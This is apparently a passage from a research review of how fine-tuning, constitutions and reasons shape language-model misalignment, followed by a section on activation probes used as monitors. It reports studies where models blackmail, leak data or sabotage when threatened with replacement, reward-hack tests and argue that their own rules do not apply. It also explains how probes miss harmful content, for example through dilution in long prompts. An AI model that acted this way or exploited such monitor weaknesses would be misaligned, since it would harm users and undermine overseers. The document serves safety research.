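In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In each model and field, they examined the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. Most had no evident link to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

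They then selected about 30 features per model that looked relevant and steered with them. Only a fifth caused misalignment, but one of these raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well steering with it worked, so a list of the most-changed features is a poor guide to what causes the behavior.

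Vetter and colleagues biased their search toward characters by prioritizing the kinds of features that earlier studies had linked to misalignment. To check this, they steered three models with 50 random features from the same pool, and the steering almost never caused misalignment. But they steered with one feature at a time, so the unrelated-looking features could still matter in combination.

### A subspace extracted before training

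Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't by itself establish that a representation existed beforehand. Nadaf therefore extracted one from Qwen2.5 14B before any faulty training. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Since the words of the response were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker:

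*d* = average *h*(reckless speaker) − average *h*(careful speaker)

The main directions among many such differences formed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four fields, including code and medicine. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf combined them into one shared subspace and removed it during fine-tuning with

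*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *U* are directions that span the subspace. The table compares the results with the same interventions on random subspaces or directions.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | misalignment fell from 27.7 to 0.0 percent | 27.5 percent |
| Added to the original model | misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 percent | no misalignment |
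| Removed after fine-tuning | misalignment fell by about a third | no reduction |

This is strong causal evidence that the model already had a general representation that fine-tuning could use. However, removing that representation throughout fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the field it was trained on. The intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad adviser, so it doesn't separate the general disposition from the narrow habit. Removing the representation after training had a smaller effect, which suggests that misalignment can occur without it once formed. All these results come from one model.

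### General and narrow solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested whether a model could learn only the fault in its training data. When they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior in other fields, it learned to give bad medical advice while answering other questions normally. A model can therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general one.

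They compared the two solutions by efficiency (how well a change of a given size fits the training data) and stability (how little the fit worsens when noise disturbs the change). The general solution was better on both. This may be because "give bad advice" has fewer nested conditions than "give bad advice if the question is medical, and good advice otherwise". If so, the solution that is lower in policy abstraction has the broader effects.

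Independent evidence comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They identified features that control misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B and penalized fine-tuning for strengthening them:

*L* = *L*(training task) + λ Σ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ(original))²

Here *z*ₖ is the activity of feature *k*. A matching term penalizes decreases in features that misalignment normally weakens. Across six fields, one setting of the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93 percent and performance on the narrow task by only about 4 percent. Since the narrow task was itself to give bad answers, this is better evidence that the narrow behavior can be separated from broad misalignment than removing the whole persona subspace is. The narrow solution seems possible but hard to maintain, because the misalignment returned when training continued, apparently through other features or layers.

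Further training can also reduce the general disposition while leaving some of the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code, this time on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the broad misalignment, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

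Such a quick recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the original change was shallow. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), rapid recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This doesn't establish that length explains GPT-4o's recovery, because the two studies used different training data.

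### A character, a style or a principle?

Style alone is an unlikely explanation. Nadaf used the same method to extract subspaces for writing style, and the overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace was only 0.182. The sarcasm features in GPT-4o suggest that tone still contributes somewhat.

A character is harder to distinguish from a principle. The reckless and careful speakers differ both in personality and in whether they care about causing harm, so a subspace extracted from that contrast could represent either difference.

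Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, favor the explanation that narrow training changes broad behavior by creating a character. Training on answers written by an "evil" character caused much more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which had almost no effect in their two models. But the evil answers already contained the malice that the tests measured, so their greater effect doesn't show that incorrect advice works by creating a character in cases where it does cause misalignment.

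Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether emergent misalignment looks like ordinary role-play inside the model. They used a probe for truth on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin, scores for the false beliefs of each figure's time rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, scores for falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

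This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 0.28 comes from the kinds of falsehood that moved most, while neutral ones barely moved. Models given more intensive character training shifted by about 0.12 and defended their characters' false beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged, while the misaligned model defended false statements 56 percent of the time. The results count against superficial role-play as an explanation, but not against a more deeply trained character.

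Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against any wholesale switch to an evil character. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt:

distance = 1 − cos(*h*(test prompt), average *h*(training prompts))

Misalignment after fine-tuning decreased with distance, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations use scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and come from the best layer for each combination, both of which make the relationship look stronger. Still, the pattern appeared in many layers and was almost absent from the original models.

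Telling the original models to be evil produced an average correlation of only −0.08, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does something different. But the correlation differed widely between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma. A gradual decline also doesn't rule out a character, because a character could appear more strongly in some situations than in others.

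Their other experiments are stronger evidence against one general representation. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3 percent. If one representation of "avoid harm" governed all these cases, the results should depend less on the format of the training data.

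Training on good behavior provides evidence for something closer to principles. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Mistral 7B model that had no safety training. They used safe replies to a single kind of harmful request, such as harassment, along with ordinary helpful replies. Another model had revised the safe replies to follow one of four written sets of principles. All the copies became much safer in other areas, and those trained on consequentialist replies agreed more with statements that judge acts by their results than with statements about duty.

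A generic "good assistant" character would not produce that difference. But the revised replies may have stated the reasons behind them, so the models could have learned a theory's vocabulary instead of inferring a principle from actions. Del Pinal and colleagues describe the results as ethical personas.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) proposes that such training flips a broader representation of value, because models partly conflate moral, economic and grammatical goodness. This would fit Liga and colleagues' finding that moral preferences depend mostly on a general sense of good and bad, but the proposed link to emergent misalignment is still untested. For now, the evidence best supports the view that a model already has several overlapping dispositions, some resembling characters, and that training strengthens them to different degrees depending on its format. None of the experiments isolates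 a principle from which the model derives narrower rules.

### Learning an exception to a rule

To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn an exception to its usual behavior. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, propose that models handle similar cases through a shared "lifted state" instead of storing each fact separately. The state's contribution to case *e* is

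*a*(*e*) φ, with *a*(*e*) = σ(*z* · *q*(*e*))

where *q*(*e*) is the model's representation of the case, *z* is a filter that determines how strongly the case activates the state, and φ is what the state adds to the computation. The function σ turns the match between *z* and *q*(*e*) into an activation strength.

Suppose all requests for medical records activate a state that favors refusal, and a developer wants to make an exception for the company doctor. Training could change how the model represents the doctor's requests, or adjust the filter so that those requests no longer activate the state. The model could then still refuse everyone else. But if training changes φ, it weakens refusals for every request that activates the state.

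Park and Choi tested seven models on a simple version of this problem. The models first learned to label even numbers positive, multiples of 3 negative and multiples of 5 positive. The training left out multiples of 4, but the models generally labeled them positive too, extending the rule for even numbers. A second round of training taught them to label multiples of 4 negative and repeated examples from the other groups with their original labels.

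Most models learned the exception but became less accurate on the remaining even numbers. Accuracy on multiples of 5 fell less, even though they were also labeled positive. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them. *Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract, likewise reports that models often generalize too early and have trouble with nested rules and exceptions.

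A shared state would produce this damage to the parent rule, but the numbers' last digits could explain it more simply. Park and Choi excluded numbers that belonged to more than one group, such as 10, so all the remaining multiples of 5 end in 5, while multiples of 4 and the other even numbers end in an even digit. A model that relied too heavily on the last digit would make the same mistakes without representing the rule for even numbers. A better control group would resemble the exceptions as closely as the other even numbers do, but follow a separately learned rule. Researchers would also need to locate the proposed state and change it directly, because these experiments measured only the models' answers.

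## Teaching rules with and without their reasons

If a model represents principles more general than its rules, teaching it a principle should change what it does in situations that no rule covers. For example, an office assistant that has learned why medical records are private should also withhold a colleague's home address. This matters to developers because they must decide whether to write long lists of rules or explain a few.

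### One sentence against a list

An early comparison used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model using a constitution, the developer's written statement of how the model should behave. One model writes two replies to a question, and another picks the better reply according to a principle from the constitution. A preference model learns to score replies from many such choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly.

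*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) trained one preference model on detailed principles and another on a general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The detailed principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. At 175 billion parameters, the model trained on the general principle was only slightly worse at discouraging these traits than the one trained on detailed principles. Human raters judged an assistant trained on the general model's scores to be almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. The detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

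This doesn't show that the assistant derived rules from a principle. The model that picked the replies had already learned from ordinary text what people consider good for humanity, and applied that knowledge to one pair of replies at a time. The assistant learned only from the resulting scores, and could have picked up many narrow habits from them. Kundu and colleagues also warn that such a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model.

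In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) keep a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct for itself any rule they might have written, which is close to what holding a principle means in this report.

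Anthropic also expects unexplained rules to generalize badly. If training taught Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, Claude might generalize that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The constitution therefore emphasizes reasons over rules in the hope that this works better, though Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behavior may not match the document.

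### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasons affect how a model generalizes. It adds a stage that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing its constitution, before the usual fine-tuning on sample conversations.

In the simplest experiment, the conversations expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B first read documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another read documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions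 on economic and cultural questions.

Documents that praise affordability could make a model favor cheap things even if it never learned anything about cheese. Each copy may therefore have learned two separate lessons, one from the documents and one from the conversations, rather than a principle that includes its cheese preferences. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and those models generalized less well.

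Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the two kinds of training depended on each other:

interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

Here *T* measures how strongly a model shows the value, such as a preference for affordable things. If the documents always add 20 points and the conversations always add 5, the interaction is 25 − 5 − 20 + 0 = 0. It is positive only if the conversations have a larger effect on a model already trained on the reasons than on one that was not.

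Of the 12 results, one for each of two values in six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a strong interaction for American values (0.16) but none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed a strong one for affordability (0.20) but none for American values. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct parts of the original method, so the null results are not decisive. But if reading a reason reliably led models to treat a preference as an instance of a principle, the interaction should have appeared more consistently.

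### Bare rules, subrules and reasons

Li and colleagues also used a more serious test. The model manages email for a fictional company, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Researchers call such behavior agentic misalignment. The constitution for this experiment explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning conversations looked quite different from the test because they were single exchanges without tools.

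| Model | Misaligned before training | After fine-tuning with written reasoning | After documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 percent | 48 percent | 5 percent |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 percent | 14 percent | 7 percent |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured 3 percent for the fully trained Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3. The overall reduction is therefore well supported, but in Qwen3 most of it came from fine-tuning. With much more fine-tuning data, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

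Li and colleagues also compared three constitutions with the same five core rules. The first stated the rules without explanation, the second divided each rule into many subrules, and the third explained the values behind the rules. The second and third were equally long, and they used the same amount of training data for all three. Both longer constitutions reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules.

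The difference between them was clearer in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm. For instance, an assistant with a rule to protect company data might argue that the rule required it to copy the files elsewhere before its replacement arrived. The table shows how often policy misuse occurred.

| Constitution | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
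| Bare rules | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| Rules with subrules | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Rules with reasons | 2 percent | 0 percent |

This result favors principles over lists more than any other result with constitutions. Subrules help by covering more cases, while a reason can limit how a model reads a rule even in a case nobody listed. However, policy misuse occurs in the model's written reasoning, and the training included both documents that argued for the rules and examples of written reasoning about them. A model could learn to write fewer arguments against its rules without learning a principle that controls its actions.

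### Demonstrations that include the reasoning

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning in the training data but kept the actions much the same. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, and tested it in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without this fine-tuning, the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

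They first trained it on about 10,000 demonstrations of a model resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehavior only to 15 percent, even though the training situations closely resembled the test. Next, they gave the model instructions about honesty, openness and deference to human decisions while it wrote the demonstrations, then removed the instructions before training. The model still resisted every temptation, but it now said more about its ethical reasons. Training on these demonstrations reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1 percent.

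A much smaller dataset, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the model only gave them advice, did just as well. It had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of demonstrations. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Claude rewrote each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and this step was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left it out, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

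Advising a user and resisting a temptation are different acts, so a shared principle would explain why training on one changed the other. But the model may instead have learned a habit of writing out ethical considerations before it acts. In one published example, the trained model lists five options, rejects blackmail as a violation of privacy and decides to accept being replaced. This habit could help the model make better use of moral knowledge it already had, without storing any new principle more abstract than its rules.

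Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Some of what they learned may therefore have been facts about a character called Claude rather than values that govern their own behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation for several of their results.

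Models can also improve broadly without being taught reasons. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used rewards to strengthen beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the improvement extended beyond the areas used for training. So when a model taught with reasons behaves better in new areas, the reasons may not be responsible.

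Documents that include reasons can also have little effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini, an older reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose good actions, including why they rejected the alternatives. The model did better on questions similar to the documents, but the advantage disappeared in more realistic tests after it was trained on reasoning tasks. Another copy, trained on documents about AIs that behaved badly, sometimes did better than the first. This doesn't directly contradict the results with Qwen, because the OpenAI experiment deliberately left out safety training, and Li and colleagues had also found that documents did far less without demonstrations.

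### When later training rewards the opposite

A principle that governs a model's behavior should also withstand some contrary training. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter loosely based on equal treatment, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and price later conflicted, a GLM-4.5-Air model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time.

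Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. Afterward, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before. The change in behavior is less surprising given that the other 98 percent of the examples fit both motives equally well, so only these 164 distinguished between them. Still, documents totaling 190 million tokens had not made the model's adherence to the charter robust enough to withstand those examples.

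In a related experiment, the models trained on examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The experiment tests whether a model can learn a rule from a description, not whether it can derive one from a principle. The charter settles some ties by the number of days since a crew's last assignment, and then by the number of times the crew has been passed over. A model could not derive those two criteria, in that order, from a general commitment to equal treatment.

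In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught GPT-OSS-20B five rules and varied the reasons given for them. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and be pro-American. One constitution gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four rules from the pro-American one. Each model learned its constitution through documents, sample conversations and rewards. When asked to explain their choices, the models gave the reasons from their constitutions.

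The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward rule-breaking. In one experiment the models earned rewards for answering certain harmful requests, and in another they could earn them by exploiting flaws in coding tests. Halfway through training on the harmful requests, models with a constitution answered 60 percent of such requests harmfully, compared with 82 percent for the original GPT-OSS-20B. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm changed about as slowly as the others with a constitution, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

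The stated reasons made little difference. The three groups of models became about equally harmful. The coding experiment left out the bare-rules model, and the other two exploited the tests about equally often. In the models with constitutions, 92 percent of harmful answers came after written arguments that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training, so these models had not simply forgotten their rules. In one example, the reasoning described a makeshift blade as "just a small weapon". Such arguments were about equally common whether or not the rules came with reasons.

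Giving reasons had nearly eliminated this kind of reinterpretation in the Qwen models. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The Qwen models were never rewarded for breaking their rules after learning them. The other study tested only GPT-OSS-20B and trained it once on each constitution. Most importantly, the "value" in its third constitution was national interest, and the reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That gives a model no reason to care about the victim of a crime unless the crime affects trust in American technology, so the experiment is a weak test of whether moral reasons would help.

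It does provide an informal test of top-down influence. In the third constitution, the cheese preference was supposed to follow from the pro-American principle, so weakening the principle should have weakened the preference. Later training often eroded the models' pro-American preference, but their cheese preference mostly survived. Khursheed and colleagues report this as a general pattern across their models rather than as a test of the third constitution. A preference could also outlast the reason for it, as habits do in people. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models had learned the principle and the rule separately.

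### Why behavior cannot settle the question

An assistant with many narrow rules can appear to hold a privacy principle, even when someone asks for its reasons, because it may also have learned to mention privacy whenever it refuses. No finite set of requests is guaranteed to reveal the difference, because any new request might fall under a narrow rule that the researchers don't know about. Better performance in new situations makes it less likely that the assistant has only narrow rules, but the improvement could come from a habit of deliberating, a change of character or a general sense of good and bad rather than a privacy principle.

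Even a wide range of behavioral tests can mislead us about what a model has learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. In tests, the model then appeared to have adopted this belief. It described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea in related contexts, defended it in debates and approved of its own reward-hacking answers.

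If so, learning to reward hack should no longer have caused the broad misalignment that narrow training on bad behavior sometimes produces. But when Jose and Stastny trained the model on coding tasks with exploitable tests, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Stating the same idea in the prompt during training did prevent broad misalignment. The documents had changed what the model said about reward hacking, but apparently not its earlier association between reward hacking and bad behavior.

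However, documents could create a new association. When they described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, a model that later learned to reward hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The difference may matter for constitutions, since a principle such as honesty already has many associations from ordinary text, while a preference for certain cheeses has few.

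*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a different problem with judging a model by its behavior. It argues that training can't distinguish a model governed by a rule from one that complies only when someone would notice a breach, because both earn the same rewards in those cases. The paper also distinguishes a rule from a drawback to be weighed against benefits. An assistant that treats the loss of privacy as a drawback will release a record if the benefit is large enough, while one governed by a privacy rule gives some benefits no weight.

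Baines and colleagues came close to testing this distinction by raising the price of the crew that the charter favored. Models trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate. After training with the 164 conflicting examples, they chose it less often as the price rose. The steady rate is consistent with a rule that excludes price, but weighing price against a very large penalty for breaking the charter would produce the same choices over a limited range of prices.

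### What the internal studies add

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) proposes a theory of what a constitution does inside a model trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the method that Kundu and colleagues used. Young's latent value hypothesis is that a model learns directions for human values from ordinary text but makes little use of them when it writes. Under this hypothesis, the constitution selects some of these directions, and training then connects them to the model's output.

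In the theory, the probability of a reply depends on its representation *h*:

log *P*(reply) = *w* · *h* + a term that depends only on the prompt

The direction *w* describes what the model tends to write. A constitution selects another direction, *v*, and training changes *w* to

*w*′ = *w* + λ*v*

where λ is the strength of the training. In Young's example with two dimensions, the first dimension is safety. The model starts with *w* = (0.1, 0.995), so it is nearly indifferent to safety. A good constitution selects *v* = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is (1.05, 1.305), and its cosine with the safety direction is 0.63 instead of 0.1. A bad constitution that selects (−0.8, 0.6) brings the cosine to −0.40, so the same method makes the model favor unsafe replies.

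If this is right, a constitution need not add a level of abstraction to the model. "Do what's best for humanity" and a rule against a specific harm would each select a direction, and if the two directions were similar, training on either would have similar effects. That could explain why a single sentence did nearly as well as a detailed list in 2023, without any hierarchy of principles and rules. It would also fit Liga and colleagues' evidence that moral preferences depend mostly on a general representation of good and bad. But Young reports no new experiments, and the theory assumes much of what needs explaining, namely that a well-written constitution selects nearly the right direction.

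Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, trained Gemma 3 1B on written constitutions and compared its activations with this training switched on and off. The differences had a recognizable geometric structure, which captured 310 of 320 reviewed cases and all 84 cases in which the behavioral score flipped. So training on a constitution can produce organized changes in a model's activations that are linked to its behavior. But the paper did not show that patching a compact part of the structure is enough to reproduce the behavior, so it is unclear whether the structure causes it.

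Seneque and colleagues then searched for a related structure in Phi-4 Mini, which had no such training and received the constitutions only in its prompt. The structure separated 32 answers given with a meaningful constitution from 32 given with a random control, with a score of 0.984 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions, however, the scores were 0.43 and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also report a match in recordings from the frontal cortex of mice, with an average score of 0.72. A structure general enough to appear in mouse brains is unlikely to be specific to written principles.

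*ATLAS* compares meaningful constitutions with random controls, so it can't distinguish a principle from a rule. The three constitutions that Li and colleagues wrote for the Qwen models would be better for making that distinction, because they contain the same core rules and differ mainly in whether they explain them. Researchers could look for a representation of the explained value in each model and weaken it. If the model taught with reasons then broke several rules at once, while the model taught only the rules still followed most of them, the reasons would have created a principle that the rules depend on. If both models changed in the same way, the reasons would have improved behavior by some other means.

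## What an overseer could do with separate levels

If the office assistant represents its privacy principle separately from its rule about medical records, an overseer could monitor the principle and catch breaches that no rule anticipated. The overseer could also check whether the assistant's rules follow from the principles its developer has published. And if one rule were wrong, the overseer could correct it without disturbing the rest.

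Monitoring requires the least from the network. A probe must be able to read the principle whether or not a rule applies, which is half of the separation test, but ordering and top-down influence are unnecessary. The model doesn't even have to act on the principle, since Zhao and colleagues' safeguard could use the harm signal in requests that the model went on to accept. A monitor therefore benefits more from a representation that stays constant across formats than from one that strongly affects behavior.

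Auditing depends on top-down influence. In an invented example, an assistant protects medical records in 96 percent of tests and refuses to write false invoices in 97 percent. When the overseer weakens its representation of privacy, the figures fall to 60 and 95 percent. This suggests that the medical rule depends on the privacy principle. The invoice rule is a control, since a crude intervention would have damaged both rules. If the medical figure had fallen only to 95 percent, the medical rule would probably be independent of the principle, although the overseer might instead have weakened the wrong direction.

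An overseer might not want every rule to depend on a principle. Dependent rules can extend to new cases, and revising the principle updates them all at once. But a single fault in the principle weakens them all, and a model may reinterpret a rule to fit what it takes to be the rule's purpose. An independent rule against releasing medical records would still hold if the privacy principle were damaged. Anthropic's constitution combines the two approaches by keeping a few absolute prohibitions.

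Correction depends on the other half of the separation test, changing one level while the others stay as they are. The overseer also has to find the representation that causes the behavior. For example, an overseer who wants to let the company doctor see medical records must keep the change at the level of the rule. Fine-tuning can fail to do this, because training on narrow acts sometimes changes something much more general. Correcting a mistaken principle also requires top-down influence, because otherwise the overseer would have to correct every rule separately. Ordering would help the overseer locate the fault by checking the principle, the rule and the act in turn and stopping at the first one that was wrong.

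### A rule probe and a principle probe

In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which would breach someone's privacy if fulfilled. A rule covers 60 of these requests, such as those for medical records, but not the other 40. A rule probe catches 95 percent of the 60 and 5 percent of the 40, and falsely flags 0.01 percent of harmless requests. A principle probe catches 80 percent of all 100 and falsely flags 1 percent of harmless requests.

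The rule probe catches

0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 57 + 2 = 59 breaches

and the principle probe catches 0.80 × 100 = 80. There are 999,900 harmless requests, so the rule probe raises about 100 false alarms and the principle probe 9,999. The table assumes that the principle probe is equally good at both kinds of breach.

| | Rule probe | Principle probe |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that a rule covers (60) | 57 | 48 |
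| Other breaches (40) | 2 | 32 |
| All breaches (100) | 59 | 80 |
| False alarms | 100 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 37 percent | 0.8 percent |

The principle probe finds 16 times as many of the breaches that no rule covers, but only about one in 126 of its alarms is real. Breaches are so rare that even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the company blocked every request the probe flagged, it would turn away almost 10,000 harmless requests to stop 80 harmful ones.

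Running both probes would catch about 92 breaches if they miss cases independently, and between 89 and 94 however their misses overlap. They would still raise about 10,100 false alarms, so the company should respond differently to the two probes. It could block requests that the rule probe flags, and send those that only the principle probe flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer, such as a large language model.

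Suppose this reviewer recognizes 90 percent of the real breaches it sees and clears 99 percent of the false alarms. It would read about 10,000 requests, or 1 percent of the traffic. The whole system would catch about 88 breaches, many more than the rule probe alone, and raise about 200 false alarms, a fiftieth as many as the principle probe.

### Probes in deployed systems

Developers have adopted similar arrangements because probes use activations the model already computes, so they add little computation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the monitored model, with almost no added computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with external classifiers. According to a research newsletter, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and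 Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe's output determines what is passed to a more computationally demanding classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews flagged activity, then automated investigators, then people.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of how such probes transfer to new inputs. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short requests and short conversations, but also tested on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly computer code. The table compares a simple linear probe with the redesigned probe they selected.

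| Error | Linear probe | Redesigned probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Long harmful prompts missed | 99.1 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.3 percent | 26.3 percent |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5 percent | 1.2 percent |

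The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *h*ⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, and the surrounding code scores −1 per token. The request alone averages +10, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages almost exactly −1. The redesigned probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request.

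A probe can fail on new inputs even if the model's representation hasn't changed, because the fault may lie in how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If it keeps only the highest score, for example, each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. One probe that did this caught every long harmful prompt but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the thresholds, because false alarms matter so much in practice. They also tried sending uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Combining the probes with Flash produced fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed with Gemini.

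Transfer from artificial to real data is another problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at every token, so its score reflects the current token and what came before. They trained it on more than a million labeled passages, some from simulated sessions and some from deployment.

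The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 1 percent of harmless sessions in a separate set. It caught 92.1 percent of harmful simulated sessions, but only 72.7 percent of those from deployment. With a limit of 5 percent, it caught 97.8 and 92.5 percent, respectively. Results from simulated sessions can therefore make a monitor look better than it is, especially when the threshold is strict. The gap appeared even though the training data included thousands of deployment sessions. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well the probe would work in other deployed systems.

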